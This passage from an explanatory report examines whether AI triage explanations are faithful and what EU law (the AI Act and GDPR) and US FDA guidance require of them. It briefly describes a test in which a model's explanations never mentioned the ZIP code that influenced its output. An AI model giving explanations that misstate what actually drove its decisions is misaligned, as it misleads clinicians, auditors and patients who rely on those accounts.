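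According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, on a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, explanations should help people audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. Auditing complicates the case for validation because it is the use of explanations that depends most on faithfulness. A nurse can check a single reason against the record even if it isn't the real cause, but an auditor who reads 10,000 explanations to find out what drives a system will learn only what it tends to write. In Wong's test, for example, the explanations never mentioned the ZIP code. Large tests that vary one detail at a time can predict failures without relying on the explanations, but only for the details someone thinks to vary.

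### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses, in Annex III. Three of its articles concern explanations.

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it |
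| 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on its output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable". It doesn't require the system to explain each output.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies when someone believes a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, as a man might if he were left in a waiting room with a heart attack. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) points out that the law doesn't define a "meaningful" explanation. She describes the right as covering high-risk systems in general, but Article 86 covers only those listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage. Software that reads lung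 scans, her opening example, would normally be high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices, so patients whose scans it reads may have a weaker claim.

The Act doesn't mention faithfulness. If a ZIP code helped to determine a patient's triage level, an explanation that listed only symptoms would arguably misstate the main elements of the decision, and a court might agree. But the decision is the hospital's, not the model's. A nurse who reviewed the case and agreed with the level could give her own reasons, and these might satisfy Article 86 regardless of what caused the model's output.

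People who use a chatbot at home are in a weaker position because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so they seem to have no deployer to ask. Whether a general chatbot counts as a triage system depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. Ankolekar notes that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act reduces this problem because it covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

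In 2018 Rudin thought it unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice has since moved towards faithfulness. In February 2025 it ruled on a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data. This resembles an ablation test. If a triage level was fully automated, a list of symptoms composed afterwards would probably not meet the court's standard if something else had determined the level.

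The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties on Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a hospital should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

### What American law requires

American law uses reviewable reasons to decide which software escapes regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

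1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

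The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, replaced a version from earlier that month. The criteria themselves haven't changed, as FDA staff explained in a briefing.

The guidance recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The output should also give the professional relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. An explanation that merely sounds right would not provide all of this information.

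Some of the guidance's wording comes close to requiring faithfulness. It says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because it gives doctors no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A language model that listed variables that hadn't influenced its recommendation would not provide that information either. But the guidance doesn't tell developers to test whether the listed variables actually influenced the recommendation, so in practice it only calls for grounds that a professional can review.

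Even excellent grounds are unlikely to be enough for emergency triage. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions. Its examples of regulated devices include an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis. A tool that assigns ESI levels on arrival would probably be regulated as a device too.

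A tool that helps a telephone nurse sort routine appointments might still qualify for the exemption, but the boundary is uncertain. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

A tool that fails the criteria is regulated as a medical device, so the FDA oversees its safety and effectiveness. For the most urgent decisions, American regulators therefore rely less on the clinician's ability to check a reason and more on evidence that the device works.

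Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, such as a home triage chatbot, can't use the exemption however easy its reasons are to check, because the exemption covers only tools for health professionals. Under the guidance, such software meets the definition of a device. The guidance refers developers to other FDA policies, under which the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. Covington criticises the guidance for otherwise saying little about consumer tools.
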